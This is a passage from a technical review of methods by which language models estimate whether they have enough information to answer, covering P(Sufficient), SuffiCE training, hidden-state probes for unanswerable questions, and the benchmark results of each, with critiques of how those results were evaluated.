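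| Llama 8B, Twenty Questions, sampled confidence | 42.7% | 49.0% |

The same facts get very different scores when presented as a full dialogue and as a summary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because P(Sufficient) relies on cues from the turn structure, which the summary removes. A threshold set on full dialogues may not work once the system starts condensing its history, as systems that run long conversations often do.

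The effect on calibration is less clear because the preprint's figures conflict. For Twenty Questions, the main results give P(Sufficient) an InfoECE of 41.1% with Llama 8B and 13.1% with Llama 70B. The appendix gives 7.0% for the 8B model and 40.3% for the 70B model on what should be the same dialogues. The city game figures conflict in the same way.

The most likely explanation is that the appendix swaps the labels of the two Llama models. With summaries, Llama 70B had an average P(Sufficient) of 15.3% and an accuracy of 32.3% in Twenty Questions, so its InfoECE should be at least about 17%. The appendix lists 9.8% for the 70B model, which is too low, and 24.6% for the 8B model, which would fit the 70B model well.

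The labels matter because the appendix concludes from them that summaries harm the calibration of small models and improve that of large ones. With the Llama labels exchanged, the small Llama model improves (from 40.3% to 9.8%) and the large one gets worse (from 7.0% to 24.6%). Qwen 72B does improve in the city game, from 27.5% to 2.6%, so the results don't support a simple rule about size. Some of these improvements may also come only from lower scores overall, which help calibration whenever the model is usually wrong.

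Zhang and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that the task "remains far from solved". In the abstract in the July 2026 conference proceedings, they instead describe P(Sufficient) as "robustly tracking evidence accumulation". The results for Llama 70B come close to justifying that description, but those for Qwen 72B don't. The preprint's wording fits the results across the four models much better.

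### Getting the probabilities

Both methods need the probability of a token, which anyone running an open-weight model can read directly. With commercial models, access depends on the provider and has become more limited.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so neither method works on them in its original form. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it.

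Even with reasoning turned off, several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the token they had written but produced an error when asked for two or more alternatives, according to users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. For a question with two possible letters as answers, the probability of the written token is nearly sufficient. If the model writes "B" with a probability of 80%, the probability of "A" can't be more than 20%, and will be close to that if the model gives other tokens little probability.

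Google offered token probabilities for Gemini models, then withdrew them from the 3.x models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. A user in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that it had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum was that the change was intended and that the 3.x models no longer return probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

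A developer who can't read the probability directly can estimate it by asking the two-letter question many times and counting the A's. With a hundred replies, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Each reply is a single letter, so this costs much less than sampling a hundred full answers, if the model gives the letter without writing anything else first.

Reasoning models don't reply immediately, and the probability of the letter depends on the chain of thought that comes first. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ a chain of thought, the probability that the model would choose A is an average over all the chains it might produce:

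$$P(\text{A} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[P(\text{A} \mid x, r)\bigr]$$

Suppose three chains in ten conclude that the clues are enough and seven conclude that they aren't. The average probability of A is about 30%, but after any single chain it will usually be close to 0% or 100%. Averaging over ten chains recovers the graded score but takes about as much compute as sampling.

The alternative is to switch reasoning off for this one question, on models that permit it. Getting the score then takes little compute again, but a model may need to reason to check whether a set of clues excludes every other answer. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show which choice is better, because none of their four models is a reasoning model.

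## Training the model's own probability to match its success rate

P(Sufficient) uses the probability a model gives without being trained for this estimate. Li and colleagues' method, SuffiCE (Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), trains a similar probability to match the model's success rate. The model gives this probability before it answers.

### How the training works

The prompt gives the model a task and the information available so far, and tells it not to solve the task. The model can reply only with A, meaning that it has enough information and should answer now, or S, meaning that it should seek more. The score $c$ for an evidence state is the probability of A, calculated from the logits of the two letters in the same way as P(True).

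Training has four steps:

1. The researchers build several evidence states for each problem, from almost no evidence to all of it.
2. A frozen copy of the model answers ten times from each state, at a temperature of 1.
3. A program or another language model grades the answers against the known solution. The share that are correct, $\hat p$, is the target.
4. The researchers train a second copy of the model until its probability of A is close to the target. They change only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter.

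MuSiQue has 1,500 training states, so its targets take 15,000 sampled answers. After training, each score takes one forward pass and no known solution.

The training minimises the *soft-label cross-entropy*:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\hat p \log c - (1-\hat p)\log(1-c)$$

"Soft-label" means that the target can be any fraction, not just 0 or 1. If three of the ten answers are right, the loss is 0.61 at a score of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.5 and 1.64 at 0.9.

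Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true success rate $p^*$, with a standard error of up to 0.16. But the loss is linear in $\hat p$, so its average over all the samples the model might have produced is the same formula with $p^*$ in place of $\hat p$. The slope of that average loss is

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{dc} = \frac{c - p^*}{c(1-c)}$$

This is negative when the score is below $p^*$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $c = p^*$. Li and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error of the score is at most half the gap between its average loss and the lowest possible loss. A low enough loss therefore limits both parts of their error decomposition, including the error in how the score changes with the evidence.

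The same reasoning applies to underspecified questions. City games with identical clues but different secrets must get the same score, and the loss is lowest when that score equals the model's average success rate across those games.

This loss is the negative of the logarithmic score. Training can't lower it by teaching the model to answer wrongly, as in Damani and colleagues' toy task, because the copy of the model that answers is frozen.

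Ten answers per state are probably enough. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained hidden-state probes to predict the same kind of success rate, and ten answers per question worked about as well as a hundred.

### Two sets of patients and one of linked questions

The first dataset, MIMIC, consists of real hospital admissions. Li and colleagues drew it from a collection of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, described in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. The patients had appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. Li and colleagues took 50 patients with each disease, and the model chooses which of the four diseases each patient has.

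*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) introduced MedQA, a dataset of questions from medical licensing exams. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn some of these questions into structured cases, then checked each case by hand. Li and colleagues use 209 of these cases, and the model has to name the disease itself. None of the diagnoses in the test cases appear in training. In both clinical datasets, an evidence state contains the patient's history and some combination of the physical examination, imaging and other tests.

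For MuSiQue, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined simple questions into longer ones. Each simple question has one supporting Wikipedia paragraph. Li and colleagues use questions with three steps, which come in two types:

- In a *chain* question, each step needs the answer to the previous one. One question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion. The model has to find the religion (Islam), then the convert (Ali), then the arbitrator (Abu Musa Ashaari).
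- In a *branching* question, two independent steps both feed the last one. One question asks when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. The people are the Dutch and the country is New Zealand, and the last paragraph dates the arrival of the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman to 13 December 1642.

Apart from the bare question, every state shows three paragraphs, with unhelpful ones in place of any supporting ones that are missing.

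The datasets differ widely in difficulty. Averaged over all test states, Qwen3.5-9B answers correctly 81% of the time on MIMIC, 50% on MedQA and 25% on MuSiQue.

### How much of the gain is rescaling

Li and colleagues compare SuffiCE with the same A/S probability before training, with a stated number, and with *Platt scaling*, which corrects the untrained probability using two fitted numbers. If $\ell = \ell_A - \ell_S$ is the difference between the logits of A and S, the corrected score is

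$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ell + b)}}$$

The number $a$ stretches or shrinks the difference, as temperature does, and $b$ shifts it. For example, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, a score of 50% becomes 82% and a score of 12% becomes 62%. Li and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the success rates in the training set. A positive $a$ keeps the states in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

Each cell gives the Brier score, the AUROC and the change correlation, which measures how closely changes in the score follow changes in success on the same problem:

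| Model and signal | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, untrained | 0.219 / 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.223 / 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.184 / 0.75 / 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.6, stated number | 0.131 / 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.162 / 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.174 / 0.72 / 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6, Platt scaling | 0.124 / 0.69 / 0.30 | 0.150 / 0.71 / 0.44 | 0.142 / 0.75 / 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.6, SuffiCE | 0.105 / 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.141 / 0.80 / 0.47 | 0.134 / 0.79 / 0.63 |
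| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.127 / 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.143 / 0.74 / 0.41 | 0.182 / 0.74 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.112 / 0.77 / 0.22 | 0.174 / 0.77 / 0.36 | 0.203 / 0.68 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Platt scaling | 0.099 / 0.79 / 0.29 | 0.126 / 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.123 / 0.74 / 0.42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SuffiCE | 0.080 / 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.091 / 0.83 / 0.49 | 0.092 / 0.83 / 0.72 |

SuffiCE is best in every comparison, and also for the two smaller Qwen models. Its Brier scores are 20–60% lower than those of the untrained probability.

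Much of that reduction comes from correcting the overall level of the probabilities. Platt scaling alone achieves more than four fifths of it on each dataset for Kimi K2.6, and between a third and two thirds for Qwen3.8-27B. Compared with Platt scaling, SuffiCE lowers the Brier score by 5–28%. A stronger reason to use the full training is that it also improves the ranking of cases, which Platt scaling can't do. When a model answers only the 10% of MuSiQue cases with the highest scores, it gets 69% right with SuffiCE, 55% with the untrained probability and 53% with its stated confidence.

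### The untrained probability against a stated number

Neither the number a model states nor the untrained probability taken from its logits is better across all models and measures. For Kimi K2.6, the stated number has the lower Brier score on all three datasets, but it ranks no better than the untrained probability on MIMIC and worse on the other two. Its change correlation is also lower on all three. For Qwen3.8-27B the results are mixed, and for Qwen3.5-4B the untrained probability has the lower Brier score on all three datasets.

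Kimi's untrained probabilities are, on average, far from its success rate. Kimi succeeds on MIMIC at an average rate of 0.82, so a constant score of 0.82 would have a Brier score of at most 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The untrained probability has a much worse Brier score of 0.219. A constant would also have a better Brier score than the untrained probability on MedQA.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer a question correctly, and compared the probability of "Yes" with a number the model stated after thinking about its uncertainty. The stated number had the lower Brier score on all seven datasets, but the probability ranked questions better on six. When they rescaled both signals using training data, with a more flexible method than Platt scaling, the probability had the lower Brier score on six of the seven datasets.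 So for this model the probability contained more information, but its original Brier score was worse because its level was wrong.

That isn't true of gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before replying. Its stated number had the better Brier score and the better ranking on all seven datasets, and rescaling reversed the Brier result on only one. The probability of a letter at the end of a chain of thought is probably a poor signal here because, as noted earlier, the reasoning has already settled which letter comes next.

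The direction of the error also depends on the model. With Li and colleagues' prompt, the untrained probability is too high on every dataset for Qwen3.5-9B and too low on every dataset for Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6. For Qwen3.5-4B, it is too high on MedQA and too low on the other two datasets. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's correction for another, even within the same family. In many cases, states with a higher untrained probability don't have a higher success rate, and no rescaling that preserves their order can fix that.

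### Which evidence raises the score

The untrained probability tends to rise with each relevant paragraph, whether or not the model can answer. On chain questions with the first two paragraphs present and the last one missing, it averages 0.71, while the model's success rate is 0.06 and the SuffiCE score is 0.16. In the arbitrator example, the model would have the paragraphs about Islam and Ali but not the one about whom Ali appointed.

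The *Lord of the Rings* question shows the same thing for a branching question, with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Supporting paragraphs shown | Success rate | Untrained | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Film location | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Slavery in New York | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Both of these | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

The last row also shows how two definitions of sufficiency differ. The required set of facts is complete, but the model still answers correctly only 30% of the time, and the SuffiCE score is close to that figure.

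SuffiCE may simply detect the paragraph that contains the answer, although Li and colleagues conclude that it measures whether the chain of reasoning is complete. When they show the model two of the three supporting paragraphs, both its success rate and its SuffiCE score are high whenever the last paragraph is included, even though an earlier step is missing. That paragraph is the right thing to detect here, because the model's success depends on it. But the task may be unusually easy, because three paragraphs contain fewer wrong answers to choose from than the 20 per question that Trivedi and colleagues gave models.

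Li and colleagues get a similar result from another measure, which correlates the score with success among states with the same kind of evidence, such as all chain questions that lack the last paragraph. For Qwen3.8-27B, the correlation is 0.50 on MIMIC and 0.63 on MedQA, but 0.26 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, then, the score mostly reflects which paragraphs are present and is a much weaker predictor of which questions the model can answer from them.

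In the clinical cases, the decisive evidence varies from patient to patient. One MedQA case describes a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and hasn't passed any stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows an obstruction, which could have several causes, and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence | Success rate | Untrained | SuffiCE |
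|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The SuffiCE score is too high for the history alone, but it leaves a wide gap in which to set a threshold, whereas the untrained probability leaves almost none. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the biopsy report in the prompt states that the findings are "consistent with Hirschsprung's disease", and a score could rise at that point just because the text names a diagnosis.

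### Training on complete evidence only

To test whether the variety of evidence states matters, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on states with complete evidence, for the same number of steps. This model did worse than SuffiCE on every measure and dataset. On MuSiQue, its change correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.67 for SuffiCE and 0.36 before training. On MIMIC, its Brier score was 0.130, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.124.

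Training on complete evidence therefore teaches the model something about missing evidence on MuSiQue, but SuffiCE teaches it more. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of states, but SuffiCE also used five to eight times as many distinct examples, since each problem supplies several states. A fairer control would use as many examples as SuffiCE, all with complete evidence and each from a different problem.

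### Predicting another model's success

A separate model can estimate the answering model's success rate. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates from the evidence alone, without seeing its answers. The 27-billion-parameter model matched or beat Kimi's own trained estimate on Brier score for all three datasets, and on change correlation for MedQA and MuSiQue. The 4-billion-parameter model did much worse.

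This suggests that a good estimate depends more on understanding the evidence than on any special access a model has to its own abilities. It could also help developers who use commercial models that no longer reveal token probabilities. They could grade the commercial model's answers and train an open-weight estimator on those alone.

### Moving to a new dataset

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on one clinical dataset and tested it on the other. Each cell gives the result before training, after training on the other dataset, and after training on the test dataset's own training cases:

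| Trained on, tested on | Brier score | AUROC | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, MedQA | 0.268 / 0.189 / 0.107 | 0.75 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.40 / 0.63 |
| MedQA, MIMIC | 0.124 / 0.167 / 0.098 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.25 / 0.32 / 0.39 |

Improvements in ranking partly carry over between MIMIC and MedQA. In both directions, training on the other dataset raises AUROC by a little under half as much as training on the test dataset's own training data does. Sensitivity to changes in the evidence carries over less reliably. Training on MIMIC raises the change correlation on MedQA by only about an eighth as much as training on MedQA does.

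The overall level of confidence a model learns on one dataset doesn't carry over to the other. The model succeeds in most MIMIC states, so training on them makes it too confident on MedQA. Training on MedQA instead makes it so cautious on MIMIC that its Brier score there is worse than without training.

Other methods have the same difficulty. *BaseCal* (2026) reports that a rescaling method fails when accuracy differs between datasets, because it fits the accuracy level of its training data. When Yang and colleagues moved their probes to a different kind of question, the Brier score was sometimes worse than that of random numbers. The ranking partly survives, so a developer could try refitting the probabilities with Platt scaling on a modest number of graded cases from the new setting, though this wouldn't recover the lost sensitivity to evidence.

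### Reasoning and live dialogue

Li and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off, for both answering and scoring. A model that reasons may succeed with evidence that isn't enough for a quick answer, so a score trained on quick answers could be too low and lead to unnecessary questions. Developers would have to sample new targets with reasoning switched on, and resample them whenever they change the model that answers. They could still ask for the score before the reasoning starts. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts success at that point from activations, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains confidence both before and after reasoning. *CALIBER* improved calibration on two unfamiliar datasets, though it was still imperfect.

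Li and colleagues also assembled the evidence states in advance, as tidy documents. In a live conversation, the model's questions determine which facts it gets, and those facts arrive mixed with repetition, corrections and small talk. The researchers chose the controlled setting so they could attribute differences in success to the evidence, and they didn't test SuffiCE in live conversations.

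## Classifiers trained on hidden states

Unlike SuffiCE, a hidden-state probe leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers record the model's activations while it processes a text and train the probe to use them to predict a label, such as whether the question has an answer. But a probe can learn any pattern that correlates with its labels, including patterns in wording that have little to do with whether there is enough information to answer.

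### Building a probe

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, follow a typical procedure:

1. They run each question through the model once, without generating an answer, and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. They choose a layer and rescale each number in its hidden states, so that all the numbers have the same average and spread over the training questions.
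3. They fit a logistic regression to training questions whose labels they know.
4. They test it on questions they held back.

The last token is the natural one to use because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. If $h$ is its rescaled hidden state, the logistic regression computes

$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

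where $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

A hidden state often has thousands of numbers, while each of these datasets has about 600 questions. With so many weights, a classifier can fit almost any labels it trains on, even random ones. A penalty on large weights reduces this problem, and testing on held-out questions shows whether the classifier has learned anything general. Kamiński and colleagues divide the questions into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

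Related examples have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the hidden states from one chain of thought together because they are strongly correlated. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because examples made from one source item were in both the training and test data.

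One control that helps with interpreting the score is to shuffle the labels and train again, which should bring the AUROC on held-out questions down to about 0.5. Kamiński and colleagues got between 0.47 and 0.52. A much higher value would suggest a leak between training and test data.

The second control is a classifier that uses only word counts. *TF-IDF*, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", gives more weight to rarer words. In its simplest form, the weight of a word $t$ in a text $d$ is

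$$\text{tf-idf}(t, d) = \text{count}(t, d) \times \ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_t$ is how many of them contain the word. If "the" is in all 600 questions, its weight is zero. If "muffin" is in five, each use counts for 4.8. A logistic regression on these weights ignores word order and needs no language model. If it predicts the labels as well as a probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that the model has worked out anything beyond which words are present.

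*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) adds a control for token position. It probes tokens near the answer and also the third token of the question, when the model has processed almost nothing.

Most researchers use linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself. But a linear probe tests only whether information is *linearly decodable*, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains. If the probe fails, the hidden states may still contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

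### Predicting success

What a probe estimates depends on the labels it was trained on. Suppose a model is given a clue about a botanical garden but never learned where the garden is. A probe trained to detect information missing from the input should classify the input as complete, while a probe trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly should predict a wrong answer.

Success probes go back to P(IK), the "probability that I know", which is predicted before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it alongside P(True). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which has the same effect as a target of two thirds. They then trained an extra output on the model, called a *value head*, to predict the label from the last token. They trained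 the rest of the model too, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe of a fixed model.

The table gives AUROC and then the Brier score for the model with 52 billion parameters. The second version trained on the first four kinds of question, and neither version trained on GSM8K:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.87 / 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.99 / 0.04 |
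| LAMBADA, a word-completion test | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.85 / 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.11 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.12 |

On questions unlike those in its training data, a classifier still does better than chance at ranking questions the model can answer above those it can't, but its probabilities can be far off. For example, the classifier trained on trivia gave low scores to everything in LAMBADA.

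P(IK) also responds to information in the prompt, although nobody trained it to. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%. On GSM8K problems, longer hints generally raised P(IK), but hints taken from other problems lowered it, so it doesn't simply rise with the amount of text. Hints containing mistakes raised it less than correct ones, but still partly misled the model. Kadavath and colleagues didn't check whether each change in P(IK) matched the change in the model's success rate, as Li and colleagues' change correlation does.

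In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi and colleagues predict whether a model will answer correctly without changing the model. They train linear probes on hidden states at the last few tokens before the reply, which are part of the template marking where the reply starts, and use validation data to choose the best layer and token. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a word-count baseline (TF-IDF) and 0.61 for question length. On programming problems, TF-IDF came much closer, with a best score of 0.86 against 0.91 for the best probe.

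The probes did less well when the model reasoned for longer. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, where success means that the most common of five answers is right:

| Reasoning effort | Problems right | Linear probe | Small neural network | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

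Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present at high effort but a linear probe can no longer decode it, since the small neural network recovers most of the loss. This may not be the full explanation, though. When the task was to predict the share of correct answers on a different set of mathematics problems, the network's rank correlation at high effort was only 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. A simpler possibility is that success depends more on what happens during a long chain of thought, which no probe applied beforehand can capture.

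### Detecting unanswerable questions

Probes for missing information mostly come from research on reading comprehension, in which a model gets a passage and a question that the passage may not answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether models that answer an unanswerable question still represent it as unanswerable. They trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

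They scored it with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged. The results below are for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters. The first two rows count a refusal to answer as a flag:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
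| The model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| The model's replies, prompt with a hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe on the first layer | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |
| Probe on the last layer | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |

Both probe rows use the ordinary prompt, so the information was available even when the model went on to invent an answer. But simply adding a hint that the question might be unanswerable did about as well as the probe on two of the three datasets. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 7.1 points across models and datasets.

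The first-layer probe is a weak control because a token's hidden state at that layer doesn't yet depend on any other token, so it can't contain anything about the wording of the question. Kamiński and colleagues later added a TF-IDF baseline on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, and it did far worse than their probes. That rules out telltale words as the explanation for the probes' performance, but a word-count classifier can't compare the question with the passage either, so it is easy to beat on this task.

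Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. They altered the hidden state so that no linear classifier could recover the label from it, then let the model continue. On SQuAD 2.0, Flan-UL2's F1 for declining to answer fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, but much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, build a probe without logistic regression. For each layer and each template token before the reply, they subtract the average hidden state of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones:

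$$v = \bar h_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar h_{\text{answerable}}$$

This gives many candidate directions. To choose one, they add each to the model's hidden states and measure how much this raises the probability that its reply starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The score for a new question is the projection of its hidden state onto the chosen direction, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, and a threshold converts the score into a yes-or-no classification.

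The direction works slightly less well than logistic regression on the dataset used to find it. Its average F1 over both classes was 83.7 against 86.5 for Llama 3 8B, and 82.4 against 87.8 for Gemma 3 12B. Its performance dropped less on other datasets, where the share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4 points on average, compared with 30.2 points for logistic regression. Logistic regression transferred better only on MuSiQue.

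Much of the difficulty in moving to a new dataset comes from the threshold. When Lavi and colleagues reset it using labelled questions from the new dataset, the direction did nearly as well as one found on that dataset. They didn't reset the threshold for logistic regression, so its results can't be compared fairly with the direction's results after the reset.

Adding enough of the direction made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, and subtracting it reduced this to 19.4%. But adding it also made them decline 95.2% of *answerable* questions. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for how well it made the models produce the word "unanswerable", and every prompt told the models they could decline. The direction may therefore represent readiness to decline more than missing information, although the two usually occur together.

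Of 100 errors checked by hand, 53 were plain failures of the method and 26 came from wrong labels in the dataset, so scores on these datasets understate the method somewhat.

### Detecting when enough of a document has been read

*Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to save computation. The model reads a document in steps of 10%, and after each step a classifier estimates whether the model has read enough to answer. If so, the system skips the rest.

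The probes use *attention heads*, the components within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Xie and colleagues train a probe on every head, keep the five heads with the best validation scores, train several classifiers on those heads and average the best four. The labels come from the dataset. The context counts as sufficient once the model has read the last token of the passages needed for the answer. This defines sufficiency as having read the answer, so the labels are the same for every model.

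The F1 scores for detecting sufficiency are as follows:

| Model | Asking the model | Probes on attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

A separate classifier, fine-tuned to judge the text, scored 79.5. Asking improves greatly with model size, while the probes do well at every size.

These scores should be compared with a baseline that ignores the text, because the label always changes from insufficient to sufficient as the model reads on. The answer is equally likely to be complete at any point in the document, so half the steps are sufficient on average. Calling every step from the halfway point onwards sufficient would give an F1 of about 78, which is close to the fine-tuned classifier's score and not far below the score from asking the 70-billion-parameter model. The probes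 clearly do better, so they detect something besides the amount of text. The smallest model's 52.6 is worse than always answering "sufficient", which would score around 70.

The savings were modest. On the shorter documents, the method processed about a quarter fewer tokens, and average accuracy rose slightly, from 37.9% to 39.2%. On documents of up to 40,000 tokens, accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 30.3% with the full text. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average time per question fell from 9.0 seconds with the full text to 8.1 seconds with the probes. Asking the model whether it had enough information was more accurate than using the probes in that test (37.6% against 36.5%), but it took 10.5 seconds, longer than processing the full text.

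Developers often don't know where in a document the answer is. When Xie and colleagues used labels generated by GPT-4o instead, F1 fell only slightly, to between 84.6 and 87.0.

### Transfer between kinds of missing information

If a model had one general representation of "this can't be answered", a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question should work on the others. Earlier work such as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* had tested only mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues compared three kinds, with two datasets for each:

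- *Information missing from the question.* SUM and UMWP contain mathematics problems, some of which lack a necessary quantity.
- *Information missing from a passage.* SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue pair questions with text that may not contain the answer.
- *Questions nobody can answer.* SelfAware and KUQ include questions such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it.

They tested six models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, two sizes of Gemma 4, Ministral 3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B. Each probe moved to the new dataset unchanged. The ranges cover all six models:

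| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, average for each model | 0.94–0.98 |
| One mathematics set, then the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set, then the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between mathematics and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer well between datasets that share a kind of missing information, which extends Slobodkin and colleagues' result for passages to current models. Transfer between datasets with different kinds of missing information depends on the model and the layer. With a layer chosen on four of the datasets, the AUROC for transfer between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, but adding the other two datasets changed the chosen layer in three models and lowered the minimum to 0.38. An AUROC of 0.17 is worse than no transfer, because the probe ranks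 most pairs in the wrong order.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the data don't settle whether models represent unknowable questions separately from incomplete ones, which seems right. The last row may suggest that they do, but SelfAware takes its answerable questions from factual quizzes and its unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the type of question. TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, probes still worked within SelfAware, at 0.81 to 0.92. Transfer to SUM then rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, with a maximum of 0.80.

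This also weakens one of Lavi and colleagues' results. Their directions for unanswerable passages reached an F1 of 71 to 79 on SelfAware after they reset the threshold, and they took this score as evidence of a broader signal. F1 was only 59 to 62 on CREPE, whose questions contain false assumptions.

### From single questions to conversations

To test probes, Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark of 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns. The tasks are school mathematics, short Python functions and sentences written from a list of facts. The user reveals one requirement per message, in random order. The benchmark defines sufficiency as a complete set of facts, so a turn counts as underspecified until every requirement on a predefined list has appeared. In 21% of conversations the list is complete before the last message, so that a probe can't succeed just by recognising the last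 message.

Language models generated the conversations, and eight of the researchers checked them. They found that some lists included unnecessary requirements that only confirmed a default. A second model repaired these lists, and the researchers dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations.

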